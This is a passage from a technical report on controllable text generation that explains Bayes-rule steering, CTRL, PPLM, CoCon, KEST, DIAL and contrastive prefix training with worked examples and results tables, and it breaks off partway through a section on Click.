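# Controllable text generation: steering language models toward chosen attributes with self-supervised, contrastive and plug-in controllers

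## What does it mean to control an attribute of generated text?

Controllable text generation is the part of natural language processing that aims to give a language model's output a chosen attribute while keeping the text fluent and relevant to its prompt. An attribute is any property the output should have or lack, such as a sports topic, a positive tone or the absence of insults. A survey of the field, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), distinguishes this "soft" control from "hard" control over content, such as requiring a keyword to appear. A simple program can check for a keyword, but whether a paragraph is cheerful is a matter of judgement and degree. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives an example in which playfulness increases in steps, and the description of a large language model changes from "an advanced type of artificial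 intelligence" to "a super-smart digital brain".

### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, even a whole essay, the computer repeatedly draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", with probability 0.77.

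A language model uses a neural network of many layers to compute the probabilities from the input. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. These intermediate vectors are called hidden activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, so changing them does not change the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt.

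The last layer produces one raw score per token, the logit. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ*, then

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting the user chooses. Suppose a model is about to continue "The meal was" and only three words are possible, "good", "long" and "awful", with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At *T* = 0.5 the gaps widen to roughly 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. Two other common settings cut off the tail of unlikely tokens: top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some threshold.

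Sampling settings such as temperature affect the quality of the text, but they don't steer it toward an attribute. A model asked for the capital of Australia may put most of its probability on Canberra and some on Sydney and Melbourne, so a random draw sometimes gives the wrong city. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely word even more likely, and it would do the same if that word were "awful".

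### The goal as a probability

Write *x* for a piece of text and *a* for the wanted attribute. An ordinary language model supplies *p*(*x*), the probability of the text. What a user who wants positive text needs is *p*(*x*|*a*), the probability of the text given that it is positive. Bayes' rule connects the two:

*p*(*x*|*a*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*a*|*x*) / *p*(*a*), or *p*(*x*|*a*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *p*(*a*|*x*).

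The factor *p*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that a given text has the attribute, which a classifier can estimate. The denominator *p*(*a*) is the same for every text and only makes the probabilities add up to one. So combining a language model with a classifier gives, in principle, a model that generates text with the chosen attribute. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) bases its method, PPLM, on this identity.

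Suppose the same three words describe a meal, and the text turns out positive with probability 0.9 after "good", 0.5 after "long" and 0.1 after "awful".

| Next word | Base probability | Probability of a positive text | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| awful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.62, and dividing each by 0.62 gives the last column. The probability of "awful" falls nearly to zero, but not all the way, because a review that opens with an awful meal can still end happily. "Long" becomes slightly less likely because its 0.5 chance of leading to a positive text is below the average of 0.62.

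That 0.62 is also *p*(*a*), the chance that the unsteered model would have produced a positive text. Steering only this word and generating the rest of the text without steering raises the chance to about 0.78 (0.73 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.1). Raising it further requires steering the later words too, which is why most methods intervene at every token.

The same correction can be made to the logits by adding log 0.9, log 0.5 and log 0.1 to the three scores and applying the softmax as before, because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms. Many methods also have a strength setting, such as an exponent on *p*(*a*|*x*). An exponent of 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, while an exponent of 2 makes the probabilities in the example about 0.84, 0.16 and 0.004.

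Controlled generation needs both *p*(*a*|*x*), which provides the control, and *p*(*x*), which keeps the text fluent. Without *p*(*x*), the most likely result is a string of words that a classifier scores as extremely positive but that no one would write. Dathathri and colleagues warn of this drift into improbable text, and the tension between attribute and fluency recurs in almost every method.

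The second factor can't be computed exactly in practice. A vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and an exact calculation would need the probability that the finished text will have the attribute for each token that could come next. The methods differ largely in how they approximate these probabilities or avoid needing them.

### Where a controller can act

A controller is anything a developer adds to a pretrained language model (the base model) to steer it. It can go in any of five places.

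| Place | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The texts the model learns from, or the tags on them | Removing toxic web pages before training |
| Weights | The trained numbers in the network | Further training on positive reviews |
| Input | The text or vectors that enter the model | An instruction, or a trained prefix |
| Activations | The hidden vectors during generation | Adding a fixed vector at one layer |
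| Output distribution | The logits, or the way of sampling from them | Raising the scores of wanted words |

The last four match the structural, input, state and output control categories in *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), an IBM toolkit that brings steering methods under one interface. Training data gets a separate row here because the effect of a choice made there is so hard to undo once it is in the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned. Controllers that act on the input, activations or output can leave the weights unchanged, and this report calls those that do plug-in controllers.

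The categories in the table are not clearly separated. PPLM adjusts hidden activations, so Miehling and colleagues cite it as a method that acts on internal states. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) puts it among the methods that modify the token distribution. The study also counts trained prefixes as a form of fine-tuning, although the base model's weights need not change. Four of the twelve systems it compares are hybrids that fit no single category.

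Today's users control a language model's output by telling it what they want, but in 2019 this worked badly. A base model continues text, and it treats an instruction as more text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early GPT failure in which the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model outputs "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Researchers who wanted dependable control had to build it into the system.

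### CTRL and the price of building control in

The most direct approach is to skip Bayes' rule and train a model on *p*(*x*|*a*) from the start. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did this at Salesforce Research with a model of 1.63 billion parameters (a parameter is one trained number), which they described as the largest language model then publicly released. They trained it on 140 GB of text and put a control code, a tag naming the source, at the head of each sequence: Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, Horror, Legal and so on. Training then proceeded as for any language model, except that each prediction depended on the code *c* as well as on the preceding tokens:

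*p*(*x*|*c*) = Πᵢ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁, *c*).

A user steers the finished model by typing a code before the prompt. With the prompt "A knife", the code Horror produced text with a scream and a weeping spider, while Reviews produced "is a tool and this one does the job well" and a rating of 4.0. Users can also combine codes. Reviews followed by "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, while Reviews followed by "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

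Web addresses worked as codes too, since many training documents began with theirs. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister gave Bush and Blair when the date in it was September 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. (Blair had in fact left office in June 2007. Control over the subject of a text is no guarantee of its truth.)

This kind of control worked well. When Dathathri and colleagues compared CTRL with their own method, PPLM, human judges found the intended sentiment in 76.7% of CTRL's samples and 70.0% of PPLM's. Objections to CTRL concerned its rigidity and the computation needed to train it. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised TPU hardware. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a Swedish model with the same design and roughly a third of the parameters, still needed 11,907.6 GPU-hours for training and experiments,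 or about sixteen months on a single GPU.

CTRL had a fixed set of about fifty codes, and a user who wanted a different attribute would have had to train the model again. Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training from scratch, but *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out that it still requires substantial data and another round of training for each new attribute or set of attributes, and that it may reduce the model's general fluency.

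The source of the codes also limits what they can control. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), three of whom had helped create CTRL, observed in *GeDi* that such codes are less useful for controlling what a model should *not* write. The web has recipe sites and horror forums, but no section labelled "not toxic". Codes are also tied to the kind of text they were learned from. CTRL had learned good and bad ratings from Amazon reviews, and it struggled to set the tone when Krause and colleagues had it continue passages from books.

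These complaints motivated much of the later work. PPLM left a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 unchanged and attached a sentiment classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, which users could swap for another classifier.

Conditional pretraining has recently returned in a different form, though. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present their three-billion-parameter model as a successor to CTRL and to later models trained with preference labels and web metadata. They accept the old criticism that with a small, hand-picked set of signals, anyone who later needs another one must restart the whole training pipeline. They instead use 844 signals extracted automatically from another model's internal features, in the hope that some combination will describe whatever a user wants.

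### Where the training signal comes from

Whatever its position, a trained controller needs examples and a target. In supervised training, the target is a label attached to each example, usually by a person. The PPLM sentiment classifier learned this way from film review sentences with sentiment labels.

*Large Language Models and Transformers* (Kasy, 2026) defines self-supervised training as predicting tokens from their context. The model predicts a hidden next word, then training compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights. Because the text itself provides the targets, nobody has to label it, which is why pretraining can use trillions of tokens.

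Contrastive training raises the score of wanted text relative to unwanted text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a parent who asks a model to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter left home alone. The "chosen" reply declines and the "rejected" reply agrees, and training makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. Unlike plain next-token prediction, this teaches the model what to avoid.

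These labels can overlap, since people may select the wanted and unwanted texts in a contrastive set, or a program may generate them. "Self-supervised" is the term most likely to mislead, because it describes where the training target comes from, not who decided what to control. CTRL, for example, was always trained to predict the next token, and its codes came from structure already in the data, so the researchers did not need to pay annotators. But they still chose which sources to include and which distinctions should get a code, and the star ratings existed only because shoppers had entered them.

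### Four measures

Claims about control rest mostly on four numbers, each with weaknesses that a later section examines.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 40 means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Researchers treat low perplexity as a rough sign of fluency, and usually compute it with a different model from the one that generated the text. Unsteered GPT-2 samples had an average perplexity of about 40 in the topic experiments of Dathathri and colleagues.

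Distinct *n*-grams, or Distinct-*n*, measures variety. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and the score is the number of different *n*-grams divided by the total number of *n*-grams. "The cat saw the cat" has three different words out of five, so its Distinct-1 is 0.6. It has three different pairs of consecutive words out of four, so its Distinct-2 is 0.75.

Control accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier or a human judges to have the intended attribute. Lorandi and Belz call it control effectiveness and average it over three classifiers. This figure means little without the base model's for comparison. In the same topic experiments, human judges found 11.1% of the unsteered samples to be on topic.

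A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely readers are to see a text as toxic. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has been a common source of these scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and another 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw will shut down the service after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

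## How can a controller learn from text without labels?

CTRL and PPLM both learned from text already sorted by source, rating or sentiment. Sorting limits control to attributes chosen in advance, and these are coarse because two texts with the same topic and tone may share hardly any words. *CoCon* (Chan, Ong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a controller, the Content-Conditioner, designed to steer a model more precisely and without labels. It takes ordinary text as its control signal and learns from text that the base model has generated.

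This control signal, called the content input, can be a single word such as "computers", a phrase or a longer passage. The output should incorporate this content and still follow on from the prompt. Like CTRL, the controller models *p*(*x*|*c*), but *c* can be any text.

### A block that reads a second text

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each of its layers, or blocks, contains an attention step that computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. This step compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights. This allows the model to use information from a word near the start of a sentence when it processes a later one.

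Chan and colleagues took the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 24 blocks, froze its weights and inserted one new block after the seventh. The content input passes through the same seven blocks as the prompt. The new block then computes keys and values for the content and stacks them on top of the ordinary ones:

*K′* = [*K*ᶜ; *K*], *V′* = [*V*ᶜ; *V*], *A* = softmax(*QK′*ᵀ)*V′*.

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of the prompt and the text generated so far, *K*ᶜ and *V*ᶜ are the keys and values of the content input, and *A* is the attention output. The queries come only from the prompt and generated text, so the model attends to the content without treating it as text to continue.

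A small feed-forward network, like the one in any transformer block, processes *A*. Its output replaces GPT-2's activations from the last token of the prompt onward, and the remaining 17 blocks turn the new activations into logits as usual. A block of this size has roughly 12.6 million parameters, less than 4% of GPT-2's total. Training it took under 24 hours on one V100 graphics card.

### Rebuilding the missing half

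The training data were 250,000 texts that GPT-2 had generated. Chan and colleagues cut segments of 30 tokens from them and split each segment, somewhere between the eighth and the twelfth token, into an opening *x*ᵃ and a continuation *x*ᵇ. So many continuations can follow any opening that GPT-2, given only the opening, has little chance of producing the right one. The new block therefore gets a large hint: its content input is the continuation itself. The self-reconstruction loss measures how improbable the model still finds that continuation,

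*L*self = −Σᵢ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *c* = *x*ᵇ, *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of *x*ᵇ. Training adjusts the block to make this number small. The same text supplies both the control signal and the target.

Suppose the opening is "The hikers reached the lake" and the continuation is "and pitched their tents before dark". After "and pitched their", the correct next word is "tents", which also appears in the content input. The block could score nearly perfectly by finding its place in the content and copying the next word, but it would learn nothing about working an idea into a sentence. So Chan and colleagues mask "tents" in the content input while the model predicts that word. The block can still attend to "and pitched their" and "before dark".

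The mask removes the easiest shortcut, but it probably doesn't hide everything. GPT-2's blocks mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so after seven blocks the vector for "before" may still contain some information about "tents".

### When prompt and content do not match

In self-reconstruction, the prompt and content always come from the same text. A user's prompt and content usually do not, so the block also needs training on pairs from different texts. The cycle-reconstruction loss provides this training, using a second text and two passes through the model. In this example, the second text, *x′*, is "The orchestra arrived in Vienna and rehearsed until midnight".

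1. In the first pass, the prompt is "The orchestra arrived in Vienna" and the content input is "and pitched their tents before dark". The model generates a continuation *y*, perhaps "and put up its tents in a park before dark".
2. In the second pass, the prompt is "The hikers reached the lake" and the content input is *y*. The target is the original continuation, "and pitched their tents before dark".

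The loss is the improbability of that target:

*L*cycle = −log *p*(*x*ᵇ | *c* = *y*, prompt = *x*ᵃ).

If the first pass had ignored its content and produced "to loud applause", the second pass would have had nothing to recover the tents from. Unlike self-reconstruction, the second pass also gives the block a content input that doesn't fit the prompt word for word, with a fluent sentence as the target. But the cycle loss doesn't penalize the first pass for pasting in its content unchanged, which would have made the second pass even easier.

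Two other losses are there to keep the text natural. The null-content loss has the same formula as self-reconstruction, but with an empty content input:

*L*null = −Σᵢ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *c* = ∅, *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁).

It trains the block to continue the prompt sensibly when there is no content to lean on. The adversarial loss adds a discriminator *D*, a small classifier that tries to tell training texts *x* from CoCon's outputs *y* by their activations after the seventh block:

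*L*adv = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*y*))],

where E stands for an average over many texts. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the block to lower it, so that CoCon's outputs come to resemble the training texts. Since GPT-2 generated those texts, the standard of realism is GPT-2's ordinary output and not human writing. The full objective is the sum of the four losses, all with equal weight.

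### Which losses mattered

Chan and colleagues retrained CoCon without each loss in turn to find out what that loss contributed. Each version then generated 3,000 texts from prompts and content inputs taken from unrelated sources. BLEU-4 in the table measures how many runs of up to four tokens the output shares with the content input.

| Version | BLEU-4 (× 100) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.22 | 105.7 |
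| CoCon, all four losses | 2.76 | 70.8 |
| Without the cycle loss | 3.30 | 150.8 |
| Without the null-content loss | 4.44 | 73.2 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 4.47 | 68.7 |
| All four losses, trained on web text | 2.90 | 112.5 |

The cycle loss clearly matters, since perplexity more than doubled without it and one output contained the phrase "first time at it at its first time at the time of". The adversarial loss looks like a mistake. Removing it gave more of the wanted content and lower perplexity, and human judges rated the topic and sentiment texts slightly more fluent without it (3.79 on a five-point scale, against 3.73 with it). The only drawback was a very small drop in the variety of the wording.

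The evidence for the null-content loss is weak. Chan and colleagues write that text quality suffers badly without it, but removing it raised perplexity by only 2.4 points and increased overlap with the content by more than half. They support their claim with a few awkward samples and a small drop in variety.

The last row of the table compares training on generated text with training on real web pages. The web pages gave slightly more overlap and much higher perplexity. Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better text, because it partly reflects predictability, and human-written web text scored 185.8, higher than anything in the table. Human judges rated the two versions almost equally fluent (3.73 and 3.68).

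### Accurate, and repetitive

The content input for topic control was a single word: "computers", "politician", "religion" or "scientist". The input for sentiment control was "is perfect" or "is horrible". Classifiers then judged whether the outputs had the intended attribute, and people rated their fluency from 1 to 5. The PPLM variant in the table generates ten texts and keeps the one that best matches the attribute.

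| Method | Topic accuracy (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Fluency, topic | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 22.5 | 50.0 | 4.01 | 3.84 |
| PPLM, best of ten | 61.3 | 96.7 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| CTRL | 86.7 | 81.1 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| CoCon | 90.4 | 98.9 | 3.86 | 3.30 |

In paired comparisons, human judges also found the intended topic more often in CoCon's texts than in PPLM's (75% to 46%) or CTRL's (65% to 55%). Lorandi and Belz re-tested CTRL and PPLM but not CoCon, so their comparison doesn't test CoCon's figures.

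Along with its sentiment result, CoCon had the lowest fluency rating of any method, 3.30 compared with 3.84 for plain GPT-2, because its samples repeated positive words. Given the prompt "The horse", it produced "The horse of perfection is perfect! It's perfect!" Another text began "The last time someone is perfect is perfect." A sentiment classifier will label such sentences positive, and it would probably do so even if the rest of the text were about aircraft patterns, as the second one partly was. Automatic perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency. It fell from 101.2 for GPT-2 to 50.3 for CoCon in the same test, since repeated words are easy to predict.

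So the 98.9% shows that CoCon can get a cue phrase into a text, which is close to what it learned to do. The figure is weaker evidence that CoCon can give a whole text a positive tone.

### Turning the content up and down

CoCon lets a user control how strongly the content influences the text by adding a number τ to the content tokens' attention scores before the softmax. This multiplies their weights by exp(τ) before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the content would have received 20% of the attention, τ = 2 raises its share to about 65% and τ = −2 cuts it to about 3%. At τ = 10, its share exceeds 99.9%, so the new block takes almost nothing from the prompt.

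Chan and colleagues show samples at different values of τ. With "Computers" as the content input and τ = −100, the model wrote about independence and democracy, as if it had no content input. At τ = −10 it still wrote about computers, which suggests that the block had been giving the content far more than 20% of its attention. The passage was readable at τ = 0 but broke down at τ = 10 into "computers or computers software - computers (computer) programs (program)". Another content input, about a donation of 750 million, produced a string of unconnected words at τ = 25. The model was trained only at τ = 0, so the later blocks had not been trained on the activations that a high setting produces.

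Content inputs also weaken one another's effect. A user can supply several, and the controller adds the keys and values of each to the stack. When the experimenters added a passage of GPT-2 text as a second content input, topic accuracy fell from 90.4% to 46.2% and sentiment accuracy from 98.9% to 85.6%, but the outputs were much closer to the added passage.

### Where the labels come back

None of CoCon's four losses uses labels, so its training needed no annotation. Its sentiment control relied on labels indirectly, because the phrases "is perfect" and "is horrible" came from earlier research on style transfer, which had collected phrases that occur especially often in texts labeled positive or negative. A user could have thought of "is perfect" without any data, and the topic words needed none, but the labels provided evidence that the sentiment phrases are typical of positive or negative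 texts.

Some attributes have no obvious cue phrase. A content input specifies what should appear in a text, so it's hard to see what to enter for "not toxic". Entering an insult with a negative strength τ doesn't help, because that only reduces the insult's influence toward zero instead of pushing the output in the opposite direction.

### A few labels and many guesses

A developer who has only a few labelled texts can use self-training to add unlabelled texts to the training data. A classifier learns from the labelled texts, then guesses labels for a much larger unlabelled set. The developer adds these texts and their guessed labels, called pseudo-labels, to the training data and repeats the process. According to *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026), the idea goes back to 1965 and has a long record of success in classification.

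Feng, Yi and colleagues (2023) applied it to controlled generation in *KEST*. They used 1,125 labelled and 33,750 unlabelled film reviews for sentiment, and 3,240 labelled and 97,200 unlabelled texts for news topics. KEST retrains a model of about 133 million parameters that acts as both classifier and generator, so it is not a plug-in controller.

A generator can also produce extra training examples, or pseudo-text, for any label it knows. The danger is that it then learns from its own habits. If α is the share of pseudo-text in the training data, Feng and colleagues show that ordinary self-training amounts to minimising

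(1 − α) · KL(*Q* ‖ *P*new) + α · KL(*P*old ‖ *P*new),

where *Q* is the distribution of real text and *P*old and *P*new are the model before and after a round of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions. It becomes very large wherever the distribution on the left gives a text a fair probability and the one on the right gives it almost none. The second term therefore ties the new model to whatever the old one produced, and over several rounds the range of its output shrinks.

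Their remedy has two parts. To make pseudo-text, the model hides up to 70% of the words in an existing text and fills all the gaps at once, keeping its probabilities for every possible word instead of picking one. A different loss then replaces word-by-word prediction for these examples. It rests on a similarity score between 0 and 1 for pairs of texts, and in outline it is

average similarity among new outputs − 2 × average similarity between new outputs and pseudo-text.

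Lowering this value moves the new outputs towards the pseudo-text but also away from each other, which protects variety.

Feng and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Plain fine-tuning on the few labelled texts scored 75.4 for sentiment and 87.7 for topic. Naive self-training on pseudo-text scored lower, at 70.3 and 86.4, as expected from the formula. KEST scored 91.8 and 91.9. When given prompts likely to provoke toxic text, KEST produced toxic outputs 18.4% of the time, compared with 34.4% for plain fine-tuning.

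Most of the gain came from pseudo-labels on real text. On news topics, KEST still scored 91.0 without pseudo-text, but removing the pseudo-labels as well lowered the score to 87.5. The paper lists as a limitation that pseudo-text helps only a little, so the method needs plenty of unlabelled text of the right kind. For example, training it to generate positive film reviews requires a large collection of existing film reviews.

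Later research on training with generated data suggests the same. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) links collapse, the progressive decline of a model that trains on its own output, to a shortage of natural data. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that accumulating real and generated data together prevents collapse, but replacing old data with new generated data does not. It cautions that the analysis used simple linear regression and may not apply to large generative models.

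It also matters which version of the model supplies the targets. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, using the most common answer among several attempts as the pseudo-label. When the labels came from the model as it changed, training came to reward agreement even on wrong answers and tended to collapse. Labels from a fixed earlier version kept training stable and gave comparable performance. CoCon is closer to the stable setup, since its targets came from a GPT-2 that never changed. Its cycle loss feeds CoCon's own output back in as content, but not as the target.

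### The base model as teacher

Several recent methods train a controller or a model on the base model's own output, and they share techniques with CoCon, such as reconstructing a text from itself. *Generative Adapter* (2024) trains a network that converts a document into a small set of extra weights for a frozen language model. Its two training tasks are to reproduce the document from those weights and to continue it. In *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025), which has a similar design, training without the reconstruction objective consistently lowered performance on other tasks. However, both methods are designed to store information from a text rather than to set its tone.

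Another shared technique is to give one copy of a model information that another copy lacks. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses this to teach reasoning, with a single model as both teacher and student. The student sees a problem and generates an answer, while the teacher also sees the correct solution and computes probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

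For steering, the extra information can be an instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a change to the model's activations that varies in strength from token to token, and it trains a controller to imitate that change. *DIAL* (2026) is the method most similar to CoCon, although it does not cite CoCon. Both add a small trainable component at one layer of a frozen model, and this component attends to a separate text that the frozen model's own layers encode. In DIAL, the text is an instruction, such as "Keep it short", and the prompt that the steered model answers does not include it.

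The training signal comes from running the base model twice, with and without the instruction in its prompt. From the two sets of probabilities, *DIAL* constructs a target for any strength α:

*p*α ∝ *p*without^(1−α) · *p*with^α.

At α = 1 this is the model's ordinary response to the instruction, and values above 1 exaggerate the instruction's effect. In the earlier meal example, "good", "long" and "awful" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the instruction "Be positive" changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target for "good" is about 0.60 at α = 0.5 and 0.84 at α = 2. The formula is again Bayes' rule with an exponent, but the ratio *p*with / *p*without replaces the classifier, so there is no classifier to train.

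The added component, called the adapter, generates responses at many strengths between 0.5 and 2 and learns to match the target at every token. This improves on CoCon, whose strength setting was not used in training. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters and took about four GPU-hours to train. In a test of how well responses express a concept such as "Shakespeare", the score rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2 as the strength, α, increased from 0.5 to 2.

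On concepts it had not trained on, the adapter scored 1.04 overall, about level with prompting at 1.06, and the two together scored 1.22. These scores combine concept, relevance and fluency on the same scale. On exact requirements such as a word limit or an output format, the adapter alone did much worse than prompting. At its best setting on Gemma, it satisfied 53.8% of test prompts, compared with 72.8% for a plain prompt and 76.9% for the two combined at α = 1. High strengths still reduce fluency in both the targets and the adapter's output, so training stops at a strength of 2.

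*DIAL* uses no labelled responses in its training, but it relies on 98,625 instruction texts, many of them from existing collections, with personas built from lists of personality adjectives and 57 more that the researchers wrote themselves. It also needs base models that have already been trained to follow instructions using examples of good responses. That earlier training makes the targets informative. The texts include 24,790 instructions to avoid something, which a CoCon content input could not express. The adapter can learn from these only as far as the base model already responds to such a request in its prompt.

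## How does training on wanted and unwanted text work?

Contrastive training can steer a model away from toxic text, which CoCon's content inputs could not do. It can change the model's weights, or a controller attached to the model, before generation begins. Expert and anti-expert models, covered in a later section, apply a similar contrast during generation, at every new token.

### Prefixes trained as opposites

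A prefix is a short series of trained vectors that a developer places in front of the prompt. In *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained prefixes for the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and kept its weights frozen. Each prefix has ten positions, with one key vector and one value vector per position in each of the 24 layers. GPT-2 attends to them as if ten extra tokens came before the prompt, but they need not correspond to actual words. Training sets these vectors directly, whereas CoCon computed its extra keys and values from a text. Each prefix has 491,520 parameters, about 0.14% as many as GPT-2.

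In the original version of prefix-tuning, each prefix learns alone. A prefix for positive reviews sees only positive reviews, and much of what it picks up, such as talk of plots and actors, is just as common in negative ones. Qian and colleagues therefore trained the opposing prefixes together. For a text *x* with attribute *y*, the loss is

*L* = 0.8 · *L*LM + 0.2 · *L*d,

*L*LM = −log *p*(*x*|*y*),  *L*d = −log [ *p*(*x*|*y*) / Σ *p*(*x*|*y′*) ],

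where the sum runs over all the prefixes, including the correct one. *L*LM is ordinary next-token training. The fraction in *L*d is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities, so it gives the probability that *x* belongs to prefix *y*. The loss is high when the prefixes don't reveal which kind of text *x* is.

Suppose the text is "The acting is superb", from a positive review, and its log-probability is −20.0 with the positive prefix and −20.5 with the negative one. The fraction is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62 and *L*d is 0.47. If an update changes the log-probabilities to −19.5 and −21.5, the fraction rises to 0.88 and *L*d falls to 0.13. Without *L*d, training on this sentence would not have changed the negative prefix.

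The toxicity prefixes were trained on a public dataset of web comments labeled for toxicity. The test used 203 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, Perspective API to score toxicity, and a larger GPT-2 to measure perplexity.

| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 57.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-2 with "This is a non-toxic comment:" before the prompt | 62.3 | 39.0 |
| PPLM | 30.0 | 148.5 |
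| GeDi | 20.5 | 166.0 |
| Prefixes trained separately | 51.7 | 78.7 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 21.7 | 85.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes, no labels | 17.6 | 100.2 |

Contrastive training accounts for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity but little of the rise in perplexity, which had already doubled with separately trained prefixes. Most of that rise probably comes from training on web comments, which are less predictable than GPT-2's usual output.

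The benefit was smaller for sentiment, where the prefixes were trained on 11,250 film reviews. Adding *L*d raised control accuracy from 75.5% to 83.3% for positive text and from 65.1% to 79.9% for negative text, with almost no change in perplexity. GeDi's accuracy was at least 96%, but its perplexity was above 100, compared with about 14 for the prefixes. Generating a text took 0.64 seconds with a prefix, 0.51 seconds with plain GPT-2 and 11.2 seconds with PPLM.

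*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) re-ran the comparison and found that the contrast helped less. It raised accuracy from 71.9% to 78.7% for sentiment and only from 84.8% to 85.8% for topic. The smaller gain for topic fits Qian and colleagues' explanation that a model can learn what sports writing looks like from examples of it alone, but learning to avoid insults also requires examples of insults.

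### Sorting text without labels

The unsupervised version receives the same kind of text with no labels, only the information that there are two attributes. An encoder, made from GPT-2 and one extra layer, turns each text into a vector and picks a prefix, favouring whichever is closer to that vector. The frozen GPT-2 then has to reproduce the text with the help of the chosen prefix while half of the input tokens are masked. A further term discourages the encoder from always picking the same prefix. The contrastive term replaces *L*d:

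*L*c = max(*m* − ‖*p*(*z*|*x*) − *p*(*z̄*|*x*)‖, 0)²,

where *z* is the chosen prefix, *z̄* is the opposite one and *m* is a margin. The term is zero once the two probabilities are far enough apart.

This procedure doesn't specify toxicity or sentiment as the attribute to learn. The prefixes come out in no particular order, so the researchers checked by hand which was which. The method worked very well on toxicity, though without *L*c toxicity stayed at 60.1%. On sentiment, the "negative" prefix produced negative text 40.7% of the time, less often than plain GPT-2 at 43.8%. Qian and colleagues suspect that the encoder had sorted the reviews by something other than sentiment. Toxicity was presumably one of the most obvious ways to divide the web comments, because they came from a toxicity-detection contest and the people who assembled them had in effect already chosen the attribute.

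### Pairs from the model's own output

Qian and colleagues compare one text under two prefixes. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, compare two texts under one model and change the model's own weights. For a wanted continuation *y*⁺ and an unwanted continuation *y*⁻ of the same prompt, the contrastive loss is

*L*CL = max(0, γ + log *P*(*y*⁻) − log *P*(*y*⁺)).

The contrastive loss *L*CL becomes zero when the gap in log-probability reaches the margin γ. The full loss is *L*LM + α · *L*CL, where *L*LM is the next-token loss on wanted text and helps keep the model fluent.

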